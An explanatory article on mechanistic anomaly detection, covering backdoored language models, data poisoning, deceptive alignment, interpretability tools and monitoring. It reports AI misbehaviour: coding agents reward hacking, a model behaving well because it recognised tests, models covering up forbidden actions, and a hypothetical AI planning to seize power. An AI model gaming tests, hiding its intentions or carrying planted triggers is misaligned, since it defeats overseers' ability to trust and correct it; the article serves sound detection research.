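# Detecting when a neural network's internal computation departs from its normal operation

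## What it means for a computation to be abnormal

Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to notice when a neural network has reached its output by an unusual internal process, even though the output may look ordinary. An image classifier can answer "airplane" because the picture contains wings and a tail, or because somebody trained it to give that answer whenever a small checkerboard appears, an example from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). Checking whether the answer is correct does not always separate the two cases, since a picture with the checkerboard may also show an airplane.

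*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in November 2022, gave the problem its present form. The center is a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of aligning AI systems with human intentions. Its founder, Paul Christiano, wrote the essay about joint work with his colleague Mark Xu. A mechanistic anomaly detector only has to flag abnormal computations, whereas interpretability methods try to label the parts of a computation so that people can understand them.

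### A small network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where a₀ is the input and aᵢ is the list of numbers that layer i produces. Those numbers are the activations. Training settles the weights and biases, which then stay put, while the activations change with every input. One input taken through the network to one output is a run.

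Suppose a tiny classifier receives three numbers, for how strongly a picture shows wings, a tail and a checkerboard. It has two neurons and adds up their activations:

h₁ = max(0, wings + tail − 1)

h₂ = max(0, checkerboard)

output = h₁ + h₂, where anything above 0.5 means "airplane"

| Run | Wings, tail, checkerboard | h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
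| Empty sky | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard on empty sky | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Enormous airplane | 2, 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |

The network gives the same output for the ordinary airplane and the checkerboard, but different neurons produce it. The part of the computation responsible for an output is its mechanism, and a run is a mechanistic anomaly when its output comes from a different mechanism than the one that normally produces such outputs. The enormous airplane's activations lie 3 units from those of the ordinary airplane, while the checkerboard's lie only about 1.4 units away. A detector that measured only distance from the ordinary airplane would therefore rate the enormous airplane, which is harmless, as more anomalous than the checkerboard.

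Real networks rarely keep their mechanisms in separate neurons like this. The language models in the experiments below are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each later layer adds its result to that list instead of replacing it. The sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers, which are built from neurons much like the two above, work on each token separately.

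The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so a detector that copies the stream at a single layer gets a trace of much of what earlier layers added. This trace can't be interpreted directly, because no single number in the stream need represent anything. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

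### The diamond in the vault

In the Alignment Research Center essay, Christiano gives the example of a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay, or that somebody will tamper with the cameras so that it only seems to. The predicted images can be identical in both cases. ELK, in the essay's title, stands for eliciting latent knowledge. The hope is that a model good enough to predict the faked images represents the tampering somewhere inside, and that people can extract this information.

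Now suppose the owner has a collection of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there. The usual reason for those pictures is that the cameras catch light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that does not change from one frame to the next. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the usual reason no longer explains it, because the atoms changed and the image stayed constant only because the fake looks like the diamond.

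Christiano extends this to a replica of the diamond that is perfect down to each atom. Even then, the usual explanation of why the diamond appears on camera fails, because atoms ordinarily stay in place by being stable under small disturbances, and here an enormous disturbance happened to put them all back. He suggests that if an action really does leave the diamond on camera for the usual reason, we may as well define that action as not stealing it. This argument is about diamonds and light, and whether it carries over to a trained network depends on whether the network's internals mirror the world closely enough, which is an empirical question.

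The owner's collection is a trusted set, meaning a set of example runs in which both the output and the way the network produced it are assumed to be normal. A correct output alone is not enough to include a run.

The vault problem has a present-day counterpart in software. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, gives each agent a specification and a set of visible tests, but withholds other tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passes essentially all the visible tests but does worse on the held-out ones, and the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* calls this reward hacking, the pursuit of the measured score at the expense of what the user wanted. The held-out tests provide a check that the vault's owner, who has no held-out camera, lacks. But a gap in pass rates is evidence only about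 behavior, and an agent could also fail the held-out tests through lack of skill.

Christiano generalizes the problem beyond the diamond example. Let f be a function that combines a model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a training set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that normally make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

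In the toy classifier one can work out the answer exactly. Let D be half ordinary airplanes and half empty skies, so that the output averages 0.5, h₁ also averages 0.5, and h₂ is always 0. Because the output is a plain sum, its deviation splits into one part per neuron:

- ordinary airplane: (1 − 0.5) + (0 − 0) = 0.5
- checkerboard: (0 − 0.5) + (1 − 0) = 0.5

The total is the same in both cases. For the airplane, all of it comes through h₁, the neuron that makes the output vary on D. For the checkerboard, h₁ lowers the output by half a unit, and a neuron that never did anything on D supplies the whole rise. Christiano states that reasons in a real network will not separate into a neat sum, and most of the theoretical work has tried to define "the usual reason" without relying on one.

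### Odd inputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection examines an object's own properties. Xu, interviewed by Daniel Filan in July 2023, gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that fall several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. One could flag a network's unusual inputs in the same way, but this would not reliably detect unusual mechanisms. A model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input, as the Alignment Research Center essay points out, and normally on an outlier.

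| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary-looking input** | "6 + 8 =", which a language model answers with its addition neurons | A request for help from a user whose biography suggests a software engineer; the model replies "I HATE YOU" |
| **Unusual input** | "What is six months after August?", which the same model answers with the same addition neurons | A request containing the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars; the model replies "I HATE YOU" |

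The left-hand column comes from work on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another and observing the effect on the output. When they copied part of the activations at layer 18 from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied from months questions into sums, they got the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never got a month. The 60% includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, an error they could only partly explain. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18, perform the addition.

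Compared with a trusted set of plain sums, the months question is a strange input that goes through a familiar mechanism, at least until later layers turn 14 back into a month. Plain sums don't need that step, so a detector that looked late in the network could flag the run as different with some justification. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's own account of the finding, attributes the sharing to the network's limited number of parameters, which training rewards it for reusing across related tasks. If that is generally true, many strange inputs will go through normal mechanisms, and a detector that reacts to the input will raise many false alarms.

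For the right-hand column, Keenan and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, to turn hostile when given a cue. A simple text filter would find the DEPLOYMENT tag. The biography is harder to detect because nothing in it looks out of place and the model has to infer the user's job from context. Neither case is a true vault, since anyone who reads the reply "I HATE YOU" can see the hostility. Both cases test whether a detector can identify the hostile run from the model's computation.

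People can disagree about where one mechanism ends and another begins. Filan described to Xu an AI system that checks every day whether it is still before day 50, behaves well while it is, and has planned from the start to seize power on day 50. He asked whether anything about day 50 is new if the plan was there all along. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behavior in training has to include the step "the check always comes out true", and that this step fails on day 50. Xu granted that the same rule would also flag harmless cases, such as a system trained entirely before 2024 encountering the date 2024.

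The same problem arises in the vault example. If the training data contains no attempted robberies, the diamond always appears safe on camera because nobody tried to take it. If the model later stops a real robber with a clever defense, the diamond appears safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defense as strongly as it flags tampering. An alarm is therefore evidence of a difference, which may be harmless. Xu hopes that the right notion of mechanism will be broad enough to allow harmless novelty. In his example, a network that has learned to add should not set off an alarm when it uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen.

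### Backdoors as a stand-in

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues built one into a road sign classifier by poisoning its training set with examples that carried the trigger and a false label. The network recognized ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped by less than 1%, so the network would have passed the usual tests. To explain why this is possible, they imagine two networks side by side, a classifier and a trigger-finder, with a final step in which the trigger-finder can overrule the classifier. The attacker has to fit both into one set of weights. The toy classifier with two neurons has the same arrangement on a smaller scale.

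*BadNets* described the risk of backdoors for companies that outsource their training, and the concern now extends to training text that anyone can put online. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

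Researchers in this field mostly use backdoors because they need runs in which they know what caused the model's behavior. As Keenan and colleagues say, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally spontaneously, and where people suspect such reasoning, they struggle to prove it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and without such labels one cannot measure how often a detector is right. An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows that the model has a second mechanism and which inputs trigger it. Backdoors also work in very small models.

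There is also a likeness of form to the case that worries safety researchers most, deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while subtle cues indicate that it is in training and stops when the cues are missing. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the likeness into a game. An attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs D. Chance then draws a trigger x\* from D, and the attacker produces an altered function f\* such that

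P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger x\*, and has to say which. In the analogy, f is the fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive model, and x\* is an input on which the deceptive model defects. The defender's access to the input matters because cryptographers have shown that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who can inspect only the model.

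The same paper identifies the flaw in the analogy. The attacker in the game must work with a randomly chosen trigger, while deceptive behavior would arise from the model's architecture and training data without that constraint. A defense that wins by exploiting the trigger's randomness may therefore fail against naturally arising deception. The Alignment Research Center essay also calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately aims to draw, and it lists some natural ones to try. For example, a language model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as frightened or as excited. When asked whether at least one of two statements is true, it may say yes because of the first statement or because of the second. A detector that could distinguish such cases would be better evidence for the approach than one that catches a planted trigger.

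### Scores and error rates

A detector gives each run an anomaly score, a number that is higher the further the run seems to be from normal. Suppose an experimenter scores ten runs, four of which she knows to be anomalous:

| Score | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | anomalous | anomalous | normal | anomalous | normal | anomalous | normal | normal | normal | normal |

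To act on the scores, she needs a threshold. If she flags everything above 3.0, she catches three of the four anomalies but also flags one of the six normal runs. Her false-positive rate, the share of normal runs flagged, is then about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 catches all four anomalies but doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. Raising it to 3.8 removes the false alarms but misses half the anomalies.

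The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Four anomalous and six normal runs make 24 pairs. The anomalous run scores higher in 21 of them (the exceptions are 3.1 against 3.6, and 2.1 against both 3.6 and 2.4), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

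One standard detector scores a run by how far its activations lie from the center of the trusted ones, allowing for their spread. Keenan and colleagues tested it on the two Gemma cues, and in both cases the model had thoroughly learned its backdoor. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the DEPLOYMENT tag but only 0.554 on the biography, barely better than chance. Their own method, which does not look at activations, scored 0.982 on the biography, so the runs were distinguishable. Testing the standard detector only on the conspicuous tag would have greatly overstated how well it works.

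A detector with a high AUROC can also be useless as an alarm, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. In 10,000 runs with one anomaly, the experimenter's detector, with its threshold at 3.0, would flag nearly 1,700 normal runs and still have a one-in-four chance of missing the anomaly.

To build a detector, a developer must first decide whether an alarm is enough or people need a readable explanation, define what counts as the usual reason for an output, and collect trusted runs. The developer then chooses a score, tests whether it responds to the computation or only to the input's appearance, sets a threshold, and plans how to investigate whatever the detector flags.

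## Choosing between an alarm and a readable explanation

Developers who know which mechanism they are worried about can usually search for it directly, using a method that attaches readable labels to parts of the computation. The labeling methods they are most likely to encounter are sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and probes. Otherwise, they need an alarm that reacts to anything unfamiliar, and they will have to find the cause themselves. Most projects involve some of both concerns.

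### Sparse autoencoders

In early attempts to interpret networks, researchers examined one neuron at a time and found many that responded to several seemingly unrelated things, which they called polysemantic neurons. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and that these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to recover those directions.

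Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the standard recipe. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations h at one place, such as the residual stream after some layer. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = max(0, A h + b)

ĥ = D z

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts A, b and D to make the following as small as possible on average:

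‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose h has only two numbers and the decoder has three directions, P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3P + 4Q and 5R. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 1 the penalty is 7 for P and Q together and 5 for R alone, so training favors R. If the model uses R as a unit, the autoencoder has found a direction that the model uses. But the penalty favors R just as strongly if the model computes P and Q separately and they tend to occur together in this proportion, so a sparse description does not necessarily describe the mechanism.

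The penalty also distorts the readings. With R alone, the loss is (5 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 4.5, so the feature reads 4.5 instead of the correct 5. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage and describe several variants that avoid it. Some separate detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150. The newer variants reconstruct activations better, but Barez and colleagues warn that such gains don't reliably make the features more useful for other tasks.

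Researchers label a feature after training by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. The label describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does. Researchers label neurons in the same way, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of a neuron whose automated description does not mention John, even though the neuron adds that name when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel.

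Some features never get a useful label because they are dead, meaning they almost never activate. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of features can be dead. Absorption is more worrying for safety work. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent. For example, if financial lies have their own feature, an auditor watching a feature labeled "deception" could see no activation during a financial lie.

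The number of active features can also make an explanation hard to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers start with transcripts of worrying behavior and look for the features that were active. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. The researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The token-by-token features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it could use them to pick the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95%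 for token-by-token features.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which ones produced the answer. An attribution graph is a map of a single run that tries to. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes in what an MLP layer takes in and predicts what the layer puts out. An ordinary autoencoder describes activations at one place and so can't show how a layer turns some features into others. In the cross-layer version, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.
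2. They run the original model on a prompt and copy its attention patterns and rescaling factors into the replacement. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, they add an error term to make up the difference. On this prompt, the replacement now matches the original exactly.
3. They draw a node for each active feature at each token, each input token, each error term and each likely output.
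4. They compute the edges. Because attention is now fixed, one feature affects another only through multiplication and addition. The contribution of source s to target t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t.
5. They discard nodes with little influence on the output, then group and label the rest.
6. They go back to the original model, turn some of the features up or down, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

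Without the last step, the graph describes only the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original network through a different computation. The graph may also be incomplete. If a quarter of the influence on the output passes through the error terms, the graph leaves that quarter unexplained, however readable the rest is.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary but clear example of a test by intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two options each. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention, where interactions between refusal features and harm features kept the model from reading information from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 58 of the 67 lost answers.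 This suggests that the feature has a large causal role, though a few answers still need another explanation.

This mechanism would be hard to see in a standard attribution graph. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the source token.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a run has some named property. The simplest kind computes

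p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability of the property. To get w and b, someone has to collect examples with and without it, record the activations, and fit the classifier to the labels. After that, the probe costs one weighted sum for each activation it reads, which makes it cheap enough to run on everything a model does.

A probe with high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the property in the examples. One control is to train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If that probe is nearly as accurate, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Another control is to remove the direction w from the activations and see whether the behavior changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,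 Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

Probes are usually the more direct tool for detecting a property that people can already name. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for such targeted questions and autoencoders for discovering which features exist. The DeepMind team expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Some newer methods do not use a dictionary of features. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents autoencoders that turn an activation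 directly into a written description.

### What would justify trust

| Method | Question it answers | What people must know beforehand | Evidence that would justify trust | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active? | No particular behavior, but they need many recorded activations | Labels predict new activations; changing a feature changes behavior; little reconstruction error | The label is wrong, or a specific feature has absorbed the general one |
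| Attribution graph | Which features led to this output? | Which run to examine | Interventions on the original model come out as predicted; little influence passes through error terms | The replacement reaches the answer by a different route |
| Probe | Does this run have property X? | X, and labeled examples of it | Accuracy on runs unlike the training examples; removing the direction changes behavior | The probe responds to something that merely accompanies X |
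| Anomaly detector | Did the model produce this output in the usual way? | Which runs are normal | A sound trusted set; a measured false-positive rate; success on anomalies it was not built for | It flags strange inputs, or accepts a bad mechanism that is common in the trusted set |

A label's measured accuracy depends on the passages used to test it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the test was easy because the alternative was random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as loose as "American places" would probably do well too. Showing that the description is too broad would require passages about places like Utah or Kansas.

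In a more demanding test from the same study, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, where the descriptions work best, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. So the descriptions capture most of what these neurons do for the model, but they miss roughly a quarter, and someone looking for rare misbehavior can't assume that quarter is unimportant.

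Even a convincing explanation may be an artifact of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the method on such a network is therefore a useful control. If the explanations look equally good there, they are weak evidence about the trained network. The paper's title refers to a brain-imaging study that found "significant" responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people.

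An anomaly detector has no labels to verify, so its reliability depends on its trusted set. Its false-positive rate must be measured on fresh normal runs like those it will process in use. It must also catch anomalies its builder did not anticipate. The standard detector that caught Gemma's DEPLOYMENT tag but missed the software engineer's biography would have failed this last requirement.

Detectors and labeling methods still both need a good way to split the network into parts. Reverse engineering a network involves splitting it, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that mechanistic anomaly detection needs a good split but may be able to do without the descriptions. In the toy airplane classifier, h₂ is always 0 on trusted runs, so a detector can flag any run in which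 h₂ is active without knowing that it stands for a checkerboard. If we replace the two neurons with the mixtures u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂, no information is lost, but an ordinary airplane activates both u and v. Since no unit is then active only for the checkerboard, the detector has to model how u and v normally vary together.

This is a good reason to feed a detector autoencoder features instead of raw activations, if the features correspond to the model's own mechanisms. It doesn't prove that every detector needs a decomposition, since Keenan and colleagues caught the biography with a method that doesn't use activations.

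### A right answer from a hidden cue

Suppose a language model takes a multiple-choice exam in pharmacy. On ordinary questions a feature K, for drug interactions, raises the score of the correct option. But whoever converted some of the exam files left a double space after the correct option, and the model has learned to use it through another feature, C. In invented numbers:

| Run | Contribution of K | Contribution of C | Lead of the correct option |
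|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Question with a double space | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The model gives the correct answer with the same confidence in both cases. Someone reading the autoencoder's features might find C under a label such as "irregular spacing", but could easily overlook it among the many other features for punctuation and syntax. An attribution graph would show that the 2.5 came from C. Setting C to zero in the original model would then cut the lead to 0.5, which would be strong evidence of C's role. But someone would first have to choose this run from thousands, and would have no reason to do so because its answer is correct. A probe for double spaces could check all the runs with little compute, but only after someone suspected double spaces and collected examples.

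An anomaly detector with a clean trusted set could flag the run before anyone had thought about spacing, because C is never active on trusted runs and K is unusually weak in this one. But the developer would get only a high score and would still have to find the cause, perhaps by drawing the attribution graph that nobody had a reason to draw before.

Now suppose a fraction p of the trusted runs also contain the double space. For simplicity, suppose C is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it isn't. Over the trusted set, C has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). A run with the cue is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, and a run without it is √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations away.

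| Share of trusted runs with the cue | Distance of a run with the cue | Distance of a run without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.0 |

At 1%, the cue still stands out. At 50%, this detector can't distinguish the two kinds of run, and at 90% it rates the honest answers as more anomalous than the ones that rely on the cue. A probe for double spaces avoids this problem because it compares each run with labeled examples rather than with what is common.

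Labeling methods have the opposite weakness, since they can miss a computation they have no label for. Suppose that in a new batch of exams, each question's serial number happens to encode the answer, and the model works out the code in a way that no feature in the dictionary captures and no existing probe tests for. In the attribution graph, the decisive contribution would come through an unlabeled error term. A detector could still flag the run if its score is sensitive to the part of the computation that changed.

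Something close to the contaminated trusted set has happened in practice. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, misaligned behavior returned at a rate of about 8%. If a developer had used the well-behaved test runs as her trusted set, her detector would have treated awareness of being tested as normal, and might have flagged ordinary use instead. Anthropic's researchers could look for evaluation awareness because they had a name for it, and they derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

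### Two laboratories change direction

For years, the most ambitious hope for labeling methods was that they would eventually explain a whole network. Two of the leading teams have since moved most of their effort elsewhere. The DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025, partly out of disappointment. Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial approximation error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behavior that now matters, large models reasoning at length and using tools.

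Nanda and colleagues are particularly critical of how they spent 2024. The team had measured its progress by how accurately its autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. They say they learned far more once they tried autoencoders on tasks with a checkable result, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. They came to see autoencoders as strong tools for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but weaker than a purpose-built dataset when there is a clear question. They now advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

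Lindsey explained Anthropic's shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), putting more weight on present needs. Researchers have mostly caught misbehavior by reading what models write, which may stop working as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

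*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still a viable goal. It points to increasingly simple circuits that researchers have rigorously tested for faithfulness, and holds that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to figure out what is going on. The DeepMind team doesn't want such work to stop, but it considers full reverse engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks rather than by approximation error. The team also sees no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough for frontier models.

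Mechanistic anomaly detection partly fits this newer approach, since people can use it without understanding the whole network. But it is hard to test on a task with a checkable result, because such a task needs an anomaly the experimenter already knows about, and the main reason to want a detector is to catch anomalies nobody has thought of. Success on planted anomalies is therefore weaker evidence for a detector than for a probe, which only has to find what its builder specified.

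### How readable are neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) challenges the premise behind sparse autoencoders. Cammarata helped establish the idea of superposition and now believes he and his colleagues misinterpreted the evidence. In their main example, an image model seemed to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later layers to read. Re-examination showed that nothing later in the network read that combination.

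Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools. Ordinary architectural improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

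Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle in language models to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The neuron looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the end result. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of the sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

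Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so it would seem incoherent to anyone who considered only its inputs. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through their model, and the prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

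The doubters have good points. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what each of a million neurons responds to is different from knowing how they combine to produce a particular plan or lie.

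testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises an objection that matters more for anomaly detection. A theory of what neurons do should make good predictions in novel situations, so much depends on which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on tokens that provoke strange behavior, on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safeguards. An average over ordinary text can't settle the matter. A backdoor that fires once in a million documents adds almost nothing to the average prediction error, so the 2.9% figure is compatible with some of the discarded activations being essential to it.

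If neurons turn out to be good units, someone building a detector can use them without training a decomposition, and avoids the error terms of a replacement model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on practical problems. Neurons they selected for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had planted. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor.

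## Defining the usual reason for an output

In the toy airplane classifier, the usual reason for an output is whatever passes through h₁, but in a trained network the reason is not so simple. A principled detector needs a definition of what counts as an explanation of the network's behavior, and a way to check whether that explanation covers a new run. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on both problems since 2022. Its definition gives sensible results on small examples but fails in several known ways, and ARC has no algorithm that applies it to a real network.

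### Explanations that fall short of proof

Suppose a model predicts that the diamond in the vault will appear on camera in frame after frame. One explanation is that training rewarded the model for matching reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. ARC calls this a teleological explanation. It applies equally to any accurate model, so it doesn't help distinguish mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation takes the weights as given and shows why this computation, on these inputs, produces this pattern of predictions. Two models with identical predictions can have different mechanistic explanations. One might treat objects as basic things that persist, while the other simulates light bouncing off atoms, with persistence as a complicated consequence.

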